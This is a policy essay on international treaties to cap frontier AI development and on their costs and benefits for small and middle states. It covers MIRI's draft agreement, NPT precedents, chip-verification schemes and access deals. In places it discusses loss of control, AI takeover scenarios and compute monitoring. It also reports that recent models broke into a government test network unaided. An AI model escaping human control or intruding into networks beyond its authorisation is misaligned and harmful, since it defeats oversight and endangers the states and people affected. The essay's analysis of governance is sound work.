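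**Small allies of a holder.** Estonia could not build frontier AI alone, and it already relies on the United States for protection against Russia. Washington has much stronger ways to pressure it than withdrawing a language model, so dependence on American AI adds fairly little to H. Estonia would also benefit from any limit that slowed Russian hackers. It therefore has reason to accept limits on entry, and even some limits on access, if its cyber agency gets the strongest models early. Being an ally doesn't guarantee such treatment. For example, the 2025 US chip rule put Estonia in the middle tier. The larger danger is a general quarrel with Washington, in which Estonia could lose both military support and AI when it most needed them.

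**Small states on bad terms with a holder.** A state under American sanctions, such as Cuba, already has little access to American models. It depends on Chinese services and open weights, and only the weights it has already obtained are safe from political pressure. Limits on releasing weights would therefore do it serious harm, and having fewer suppliers in third countries would leave it more exposed to China. It also needs chips to run downloaded models, so strict chip controls could deprive it of this fallback even if Chinese companies kept publishing their weights. A state at odds with Beijing is usually better placed. China blocked much of Lithuania's trade in 2021, after Taiwan opened an office there under its own name, but Lithuania can still buy American AI, and any Chinese model it has already downloaded will keep working.

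## Agreements that restrain the leading developers themselves

Unlike limits on entry, access and release, a cap on development would also hold back the American and Chinese developers that already lead.

### What a cap does to the sum

In the formula net gain = N − H − F, H is how much a limit increases the harm from the holders. A limit on entry can at best leave H at zero, but a cap can reduce that harm, which makes H negative and raises the state's net gain.

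H also includes accidents with the holders' systems. The leading developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so the worst accident will probably begin in one of their data centres. Keeping Brazil or South Korea away from the frontier would not prevent it, and could make it more likely if the chips that other countries could not buy went into larger training runs in the United States.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years there is a 10 per cent chance that a holder uses much stronger AI to inflict a loss of 100 on a small state. There is also a 5 per cent chance that a holder loses control of a system, with the same loss. If a cap lowers these chances to 4 and 1 per cent,

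H = (0.04 + 0.01 − 0.10 − 0.05) × 100 = −10

Let N be 0.5, as in the earlier example of an agreement on chips, and let F be 3, because the state has to wait for better AI. The net gain is 0.5 + 10 − 3 = 7.5, whereas the agreement on chips left the state 1.5 units worse off. Nearly all of the gain comes from the holders' restraint, so the gain disappears if they cheat or if the dangers were never that large.

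### The disarmament promise in the NPT

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also binds the treaty's nuclear-armed members. It requires negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no limit on warheads. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, but its advisory opinions are not binding.

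The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but many non-nuclear states still regard the promise as unkept. More than half a century after the treaty took effect, all five recognised powers are modernising their arsenals, and the agreements between the two largest have been lapsing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. In 2017, frustrated states wrote their own treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. By Finke's count it has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

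A similar promise about AI would probably disappoint small states in the same way. A useful cap would need numerical limits and inspectors who check the leading developers from the start.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal with both comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

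The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, except for uses such as medicine that the coalition's technical body authorises |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Prohibited, with the same exceptions |

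The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow.

Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If run efficiently, they would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden cluster would be too slow for a prohibited run. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would check what the chips were doing, for example by measuring power use and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

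The draft also bans some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do in two years what takes 144 today, and inspectors would soon have to search people's homes for computers.

People could keep using existing models, including open weights they had already downloaded. In 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research by themselves. But they warned that if dangerous models already existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them, which is harder than detecting training. OpenAI's latest models have since broken into AISI's most difficult test network without help, so an agreement signed now might have to restrict some current models too.

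Countries that stayed out of the coalition would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent supervised chips in member states, though the coalition could end that. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from these countries. If any country, inside or outside the coalition, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. Members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

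### The terms for a state without frontier AI

A state without frontier AI would give up any chance of building its own. It would also have to declare its larger clusters, police its researchers and accept foreign inspectors. In return, the leaders would stop their frontier development, and the state could buy chips from other members with a presumption of approval. For a country that was never going to build a frontier model, this exchange is much better than an agreement that only limits new entrants.

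The governance terms are worse for states without frontier AI than the NPT's are for states without nuclear weapons. An Executive Council would decide everything by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The IAEA's board, to which Scher and colleagues compare it, has 35 members, most of them from states without nuclear weapons. Any member could ask for a surprise inspection, but the council would have to approve it, so Washington or Beijing could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The two could also amend the treaty for everybody, since amendments need only the council's consent. If an American strike hit the wrong building, the council could not formally find against the United States without American agreement.

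A small state would therefore depend on the United States and China to watch each other. Both have good reason to, and the draft supports each doing its own verification, with full access to the technical body's information. But if both found it convenient to relax the limits, no other member could stop them.

### Middle powers in a race

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) presents the main argument that middle powers cannot safely leave the leaders unrestrained. It assumes that AI progresses rapidly and does most AI research, and that no international agreement prevents dangerous development. On those assumptions, it predicts that the superpowers will race for superintelligence, with three possible endings: one superpower permanently dominates the world, a trailing superpower attacks before it loses, or people lose control of the AI, which could mean human extinction.

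A middle power can neither win this race nor stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the leaders by withholding chips, chipmaking machines or components, but the authors expect the superpowers to replace those supplies within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would be hard to say exactly which research would trigger a strike, and the threat allows no smaller response.

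The remaining option is called the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins the AI race. The superpower has to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a war with its rival, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nobody can force it to. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the ally's chance of keeping its sovereignty this way is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent.

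The poor odds give a middle power good reason to want the race stopped, but they do not show that it should leave its patron in the meantime. A neutral country would suffer from a superpower war or a loss of control over AI just as an ally would, and it might have even less protection from the winner.

The same group has drafted a second agreement, under which middle powers would act together without waiting for either superpower. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country carried on with dangerous research, members would jointly raise the penalties, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence against the project. The group hopes that one superpower would eventually join to pressure the other, and that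 both would then accept verified limits like MIRI's.

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. But they would then have to restrict their use of American AI and risk a trade war with the country that protects much of Europe. The group also concedes that sanctions might fail once a superpower thought superintelligence was within reach. Middle powers would therefore have to make large sacrifices before most of their voters are likely to see the danger.

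### Whether the leader's advantage keeps growing

Both proposals assume that a lead in AI grows once AI automates research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sets out the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*: better AI finds improvements faster, which produces still better AI, so a small initial lead can expand quickly.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Let the leader's AI start at level 1.2 and the follower's at 1.0. In each period, AI at level A improves by a factor of 1 + 0.5A. These are the leader's levels divided by the follower's:

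| Situation | Start | After two periods | After four periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower works alone | 1.20 | 1.43 | 2.84 |
| Follower closes half the remaining gap each period by copying | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

Automated research produces a runaway lead only in the first case, and so far the world has looked more like the second. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes a "rubber band" effect in which open models keep catching up. According to the paper, how long this lasts depends on the contest between companies that protect their models and those that reproduce them more cheaply. In a race run by governments, the leader would guard its weights and methods much more closely and might release nothing.

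A follower can fall further behind in capability even if its lag in time stays constant. If AI improves threefold a year, the leader's system is 1.44 times as capable as that of a follower four months behind. If progress speeds up to tenfold a year, the same four-month lag makes the leader's system 2.15 times as capable.

A large technical lead might also bring less military power than the argument assumes. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that opponents in war adapt, and that highly capable AI would face many of the obstacles that make decisive victories rare today. The war in Iran gives this some support, since very fast targeting did not produce a decisive result, although the AI used there was far short of superintelligence.

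If the leader's advantage does not keep growing, middle powers have more time, more choices and less reason to isolate a superpower economically. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that they bargain with the United States for access.

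Part of the case for a cap would still hold. An AI that escapes human control is dangerous even if its maker is only a month ahead. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also considers a plateau, and still predicts that middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automate large parts of their economies.

### Whether the leaders would join and comply

Neither superpower has accepted a cap. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and thinks that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing, but argue that it would appear if leaders understood the risk, since no government gains from a system that nobody controls. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a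 race raises the risk of a great-power war as well as a loss of control. These arguments will persuade only governments that believe in the danger, because a government that trusts its engineers will see a cap as giving up an advantage.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore proposes smaller steps first, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, secure channels between officials, and advance notice of major training runs. There has been a little progress on this. Amodei notes that in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

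Anthropic has also held back on its own. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (announcement quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

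The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the delay would be slightly longer but still small because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expects a larger effect from a different rule that makes developers wait before using a new model to improve the next one. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

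These estimates come from a model and are very uncertain, but even several times the estimate would give a health ministry little extra time to repair its systems. The six weeks may do more good by improving security, if that prevents a theft of the weights. Lifland concludes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, which the United States probably cannot manage without an agreement with China because the US lead is too short.

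An agreement would also need a way to detect violations. Large data centres are easy to find, but an inventory that covered groups as small as 16 chips would have to include chips smuggled into China. Small experiments are even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced around half of the new methods behind two well-known models on fewer than eight H100s, which is too few to detect reliably.

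Scher lists 28 possible checks, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automated reviews of code. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to find. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Limits that let this much research continue could still slow the leading developers greatly, though the remaining research would be a worry if one government controlled most of it.

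### Burdens on the weaker members

MIRI concedes that small countries are the most likely to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, because it is large relative to their economies. The council's members would pay for the central body, and MIRI wants richer members to share other costs, give technical help and open their computing clusters for socially useful work. A poor country would have few clusters to declare anyway. South Korea or France would have many more, and the agreement would also interrupt the careers of some of their researchers.

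Unequal treatment may cause more resentment than the expense does. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites, and the superpowers probably have most of the large sites of this kind. Scher and colleagues admit that this exception could hurt the agreement if members saw it as unfair. The threat of force is also unequal, since nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in the United States.

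A freeze would also preserve the present ranking. American and Chinese companies could keep running models that took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, while a Korean company could never train one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI's researchers cite as a precedent, had the same problem. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japanese naval leaders resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

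The best reply is that a fixed gap is safer than a growing one, because a country without frontier AI could strengthen its defences against models that had stopped improving. But it would still rent its best AI from abroad, and the draft does not oblige the owners to serve it. An order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June would remain possible.

Delay also has an economic cost. The draft encourages specialised AI for purposes such as drug discovery, so the loss would come from general models that nobody trains. Suppose a state forgoes 3 per cent of its GDP, close to the IMF paper's optimistic figure for emerging markets, every year for ten years. It loses 0.3 of a year's GDP in total. If a catastrophe would cost it 30 years' GDP, the state breaks even when the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point (0.3/30). If it forgoes 20 per cent a year,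 roughly UNDP's figure after a decade, the delay must lower that chance by 6.7 points for the state to break even.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. If the risk is that high, a cap that removed most of it would be worth the delay under either estimate of the benefits lost. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should probably reject the delay, especially since more advanced AI could bring benefits well beyond those estimates, including cures that people alive now would miss.

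### How an agreement could end

What states give up under a cap depends on how long it lasts. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none listed conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

Finke considers several ways to decide when to relax a limit on training. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it would relax the limit whether or not AI had become safe, and developers could spend the time preparing to start again. A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. An absence of accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because models under the limit might be harmless even if stronger ones were not.

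Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A fixed term can give weaker states some leverage. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states could no longer make renewal depend on disarmament. A five-year agreement would give small states that opportunity at each renewal, provided they had a vote. In Finke's scenario, only the NATO countries and China sign, so most of the world would have no vote.

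A member could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would need to respond if an outsider began to catch up. A small state that needs a year to prepare its hospitals and water systems for a new AI ability would have only four months before a leading developer could resume training.

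MIRI's draft agreement requires a state to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and to hand over or disable its large clusters before it leaves. The coalition could probably impose these terms on a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China complying after deciding to race.

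## Terms that could make limits worth accepting

A country without frontier AI can't force the United States or China to keep a promise, and the security assurances Ukraine received when it gave up its nuclear weapons show the risk of relying on goodwill. Better terms would leave the country with something it can withhold if the stronger state breaks its promise, or give it something the stronger state can't take back.

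### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht wants governments to bargain with AI companies directly. He described the deal in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which makes a podcast about AI. The host country offers a site, electricity and quick permits for a large data centre, which cloud companies might well pay for. In return, an AI company promises in writing to make the same models available there as in the United States. Leicht thinks a government has a good chance of such a deal if it can get a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years.

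The companies have reasons to agree. They are short of computing power to serve customers, and keeping it all in one country exposes them to local protests and to a single government. They also care a great deal about speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value, which is more than an American facility would lose if its electricity price doubled. A country with expensive power can therefore still compete if it builds quickly. Germany, which has the longest timelines, comes last in Carnegie's ranking, while India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

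When Leicht gave the interview, no deal contained such a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates had struggled just to get Washington's permission to import the chips, and Norway had negotiated its project before access seemed to be at risk.

Leicht prefers contracts with companies because the US government tends to bring other disputes into its agreements. In December 2025 it raised food safety standards in talks on a technology deal with Britain. That deal is also slight evidence against his view, since OpenAI went back on its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices. But a company with money invested abroad has a reason to defend its customers there. If the US government planned to restrict foreign access, Anthropic and Nvidia could ask it to exempt the countries that host their data centres.

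Leicht's guarantee covers only models on general sale. He called the June cut-off a "red herring" because Americans had lost Fable 5 too, so no foreign market had been treated worse. The guarantee would not have helped the foreign organisations that then waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5, which was never on general sale.

Leicht expects that host countries will have to meet security standards for restricted models of this kind. Washington would probably set those standards, which would also cover ties to China. His interviewer mentioned a Wired report that Anthropic had helped to provoke the June order by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a Korean company that American officials accused of having ties to China. Hosting a data centre may therefore secure a country access to the models its businesses want, but not to the restricted models its cyber agency needs.

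### Why the contract binds a company better than its government

A supplier that thinks only of its own interest will keep its promise as long as

G < q × s × K

G is what it would gain by cutting off access. K is the value of its data centres in the host country, s is the share of that value it would lose if the host retaliated, for instance by turning off the power, and q is the chance that the host would retaliate.

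Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has $10 billion of data centres in the country. It could save some of the chips by moving them, so s is 0.6. The host might hold back because its own firms use the data centres, so q is 0.5. The company's expected loss from breaking its word is 0.5 × 0.6 × $10 billion = $3 billion. If it could earn an extra $1 billion by selling the computing power to Americans instead, it is better off keeping its word.

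The company's government would lose less from a cut-off because it doesn't own the data centres. Suppose it counts a tenth of the company's loss as its own, or $0.3 billion, and expects a cut-off to win it $2 billion in a trade dispute. It would order the cut-off, and the company would obey because defying the order could cost it, say, $50 billion in penalties and lost business at home.

| Who decides | Gain from cutting access | Expected loss | Result |
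|---|---|---|---|
| Company, free to choose | $1 billion | $3 billion | Access continues |
| Government | $2 billion | $0.3 billion | Government orders a cut-off |
| Company, under the order | $50 billion in costs avoided | $3 billion | Company obeys |

Without lobbying by the company, the country would need about $67 billion of data centres (2 ÷ 0.03) to deter the government. Lobbying could work with much less, because the company would want to avoid its $3 billion loss, and the government would hold back if it counted at least two-thirds of that loss as its own. Lobbying is the most realistic part of Leicht's plan, but it depends on the company's standing in Washington, and Anthropic's was poor in 2026. It would also fail in a security crisis, when officials might value a cut-off at far more than any data centre.

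The company's own promise also weakens over time, because computing equipment makes up most of a data centre's cost and chips go out of date. If the $10 billion falls in value to $3 billion, the expected loss is only $0.9 billion, less than the company would gain by breaking the contract. A host should therefore ask for regular new investment rather than one large building.

### Chip supplies and an AI that refuses orders

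Tom Davidson of Forethought proposes a plan meant to bind the American government too. Liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries, would carry it out. In the first stage, they would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances. They would help the United States compete with China and, in return, insist on the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces.

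If the United States refused, its allies would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits this is far outside what politicians would consider today. He also suggests that allies buy large stakes in the AI companies once they are listed, in return for guarantees. Much later, allies might demand "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access once it no longer needed their chips.

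Davidson thinks the first stage might be enough. AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete and keep only a small share of that value, other countries could remain rich and fairly strong indefinitely.

Threatening to supply China is an awkward way to enforce an agreement on limits, because carrying out the threat would help the Chinese developers that American chip controls are meant to hold back. Several nervous allies would also have to act together. Only countries in the chip supply chain could make the threat, which rules out Kenya.

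The second stage applies if the United States pulls far ahead anyway. The allies would first ask for a pause. They would also demand that superintelligence, when it came, refuse to help anyone subjugate them. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. Davidson's hopeful argument is that it would give up only the option of seizing control of other countries, which it doesn't much want.

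He also explains why such a promise would be hard to trust. An inspector could perhaps check how developers had trained the AI to refuse, but would also have to confirm that the United States could not retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one, change the law or bomb the data centres it ran on. Davidson compares checking all this to predicting "who would win this civil war". A binding promise would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which he concedes might seem insane to Americans. It might alarm their allies too, since nobody could correct the system if its training had gone wrong.

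Davidson expects a gradual handover, with no clear moment after which people could no longer take back control. A small country would then never know whether its guarantee was in force. His more modest early demands look better. They are that the US government disclose the written rules its most powerful AI systems follow, and that military AI obey international law. Neither would stop a determined government, but both would make a change of policy easier to see. He advises the allies to start early, because they will lose leverage as the American lead grows.

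### Promises built into chips

Part of the verification problem might be easier to solve in hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device that would seal an AI chip and a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done without revealing everything else about the work. It could also block computations that broke agreed rules.

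States could use such chips to give each other "sovereignty guarantees", assurances that one state's AI will not threaten another's independence, even if the first state becomes much richer. One version would be a promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. This would protect nuclear powers and their allies, but a non-aligned state has no deterrent to preserve. A broader version would forbid other powerful offensive weapons. For example, a drone's processor might prove that its AI was trained to refuse offensive missions. Aarne and Petrie rank this among their most speculative ideas.

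Aarne and Petrie also describe a serious limitation of sovereignty guarantees. The leader could go on developing AI as long as it avoided the dangerous technologies that people could foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the lagging states would be far behind in wealth and technology and poorly placed to renegotiate. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states might do better to use their leverage early and demand a "balance of power guarantee", which stops any state from getting too far ahead in AI. Leaders would much prefer to offer sovereignty guarantees, which let them keep their lead.

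One form of the balance of power guarantee would suit a non-frontier state especially well. The leader would load its model onto guarded chips in that state. The host could use the model in complete privacy but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader could not withdraw the model. A ministry with such a copy could have kept using it through the June cut-off and searched its tax system for flaws without leaving a record on American computers. The copy would become outdated, so the state would also want a right to later models.

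The chips would enforce some of the terms even if the leader broke its word. They would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large majority, had signed them cryptographically. A state able to make its own chips could leave by producing ones without these controls, but this would take time and give the others some warning. Another version would let each bloc disable much of the other's computing power. Small states would be protected only if the agreement also gave them a signing key, and the technology doesn't require that.

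Everyone would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each make a security processor, and that every device contain both, with a lock that closes if their outputs differ. Countries outside the blocs could rely on the device unless the blocs colluded. Inspectors would also take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. They would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 5 per cent chance of catching a batch of 50. These rules would make large-scale cheating risky, but stealing a model might take only one altered device.

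### Certified countries and shared benefits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an arrangement that needs no new hardware. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, if their laws met minimum safety standards and they could enforce those laws. In one version, national regulators would license every model that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, the firms that trained such models, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

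Members would enforce the standards through their own trade laws. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that adopt these bans. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, so governments often leave it to others. These bans would apply automatically, and governments would have to act to prevent them.

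A state without frontier AI would have to pass and enforce a licensing law. This might take little effort if it had few large data centres, and the organisation could monitor firms on its behalf. In return, the state would keep its access to AI products and chips and gain some protection from careless developers elsewhere. Unlike a limit on entry, the standards would apply to American and Chinese companies too, and a newcomer could still build frontier AI if its country qualified. The import ban would also give non-frontier states a way to withhold their business from the leaders.

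They would find it much harder to use that power against the United States than against a small offender. A European government that banned every product made with American AI would badly damage its own economy. Trager and colleagues admit that if a few key markets left, others might follow and the stricter agreement could collapse. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for their militaries and intelligence agencies, so it would not limit some of frontier states' most threatening uses of AI. Its governance terms are at least better than those of MIRI's draft, because non-frontier states would have seats on the board, although the strongest states might demand permanent seats or extra votes.

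Certification might attract poor countries more if it came with a share of AI's gains. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to widen and speed up international access to those gains. The motives include economic development and giving poorer countries more control over their own technology. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising that report, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits.

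If the holder of a frontier model stops cooperating, a country keeps the chips, trained engineers and profits it has already received but loses access to the hosted model. A cautious government should therefore prefer such resources to access, even if access is worth more at first. Holders will probably prefer to share access, because they can withdraw it and it doesn't help anyone build a competitor.

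### How far behind a state can be and still get a deal

A leader has to want something from a laggard before it will share anything. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model this with two states that are both trying to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would change their strategic position. In each period, both states decide whether to do research. Research costs 1 unit and may produce a discovery, but nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. The payoffs are:

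- Each state earns α/2 per period from every discovery that both have.
- The leader earns α per period from every discovery that only it has.
- The state that reaches the breakthrough first gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.
- Research sometimes causes a failure, such as an accident, which costs both states λ.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both stop cooperating for good. The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

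In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. A period of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery and causes expected damage of 0.25 to each state. Future payoffs lose 5 per cent of their value per period, so an income of 1 in every later period is worth 19 today. A laggard with no hope of winning would still do research, because it would pay 1.25 and gain 0.4 × 0.45 × 19 = 3.4 on average. The size of the gap then decides whether the pact holds:

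| Leader's advantage in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the pact | Would keep it | Race |
| 2 | Keeps the pact | Keeps the pact | No race |
| 3 or more | Would keep it | Breaks the pact | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind won't give up the race because its chance of winning is too good. If it is three behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries because it is very likely to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". Higher stakes can help, because a leader with more to lose will share with a more distant rival. When Stafford and Trager lower the stakes by reducing κ from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

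A state that is very far behind may do even worse. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, it will give up research on its own, so the leader has no reason to give it anything in return. Most poor countries are probably in this position, since they will not build frontier AI whatever anyone offers them. But if the leader fears accidents in a trailing state's laboratories, it may share technology to prevent them, however far behind that state is.

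Deals that offer money also look doubtful in the model. The leader's advantage grows while it pays, and once the laggard is no longer a threat, the payments stop. A laggard that foresees this will start racing earlier, and a leader that expects the earlier race may never make the deal. Shared discoveries avoid the problem because they keep the gap constant. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. By the same reasoning, a country that accepts only hosted access gradually loses the ability to punish a broken promise.

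The pact can survive without perfect inspection. It holds for some parameter values in two further versions of the model, where the laggard can do research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard is tempted to do secret research only if the breakthrough seems near enough, and failures seem rare and minor enough, to justify the risk.

Stafford and Trager see the NPT as a bargain of this kind. Washington and Moscow first agreed on a ban alone, then added promises about peaceful nuclear technology after other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. The promises applied to every member, so countries with no prospect of a bomb also benefited. Kenya might likewise gain from terms that South Korea and France won, if those terms were in a treaty rather than in separate contracts.

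However, the model ends with the breakthrough. The laggard, having agreed to lose the race, then bears the cost κ and has no further moves. A technology-sharing pact would therefore need some guarantee about how the winner behaves afterwards, which is the hardest part of Davidson's plan.

### Building frontier AI together

Middle powers could instead refuse limits on entry and build a frontier model jointly. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that this is feasible. They think a country on its own must either depend on foreign AI or fall behind by avoiding it. Partners would pool money, computing power, researchers and data, and would have guaranteed access to the resulting models.

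Pooling makes economic sense because a model costs the same to train however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, likens training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and each pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, that count includes people who have moved to American companies and may not want to leave.

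The main obstacle is computing power. In October 2025, the large clusters on record in the United States were equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and those in the other G7 countries to about 79,000. Europe plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026) says that Europe has roughly a tenth of American capacity and that a large gap will probably last through 2030. Data centres in different countries can now work on one training run, but this only pools existing chips, and nobody has shown that the newest methods work at the largest scale.

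Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, guesses that a serious attempt would take about three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips, six times the minimum planned for the gigafactories. He puts the whole cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying chips and housing them in data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters and industries on side, for example with energy subsidies | 80 |
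| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented computing and existing supercomputers | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Abecassis and colleagues project much lower costs for 2028, with the leading training run at $6.6 billion and the leading cluster at $20.6 billion. Leicht's total is larger mainly because he counts the experiments, further training and coding agents that a developer needs besides its final run. His numbers are rough, as he says, but he is probably closer to the cost of staying at the frontier. Even $125 billion a year is only about a sixth of what the World Bank expects the five big American cloud companies to invest in 2026, though the comparison is a little unfair because those companies also serve huge numbers of customers.

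The project would also depend at the start on the United States, the country whose hold it is meant to escape, for Nvidia's chips and American coding agents. Leicht proposes protecting this supply by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and raw materials. Davidson wants to exchange largely the same leverage for access, and the middle powers can't use it for both.

Washington could also tempt members away one at a time by offering new data centres or exemptions from export controls. Leicht therefore proposes that each government pay a large share up front, with no refund if it leaves. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia might begin, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with the United States.

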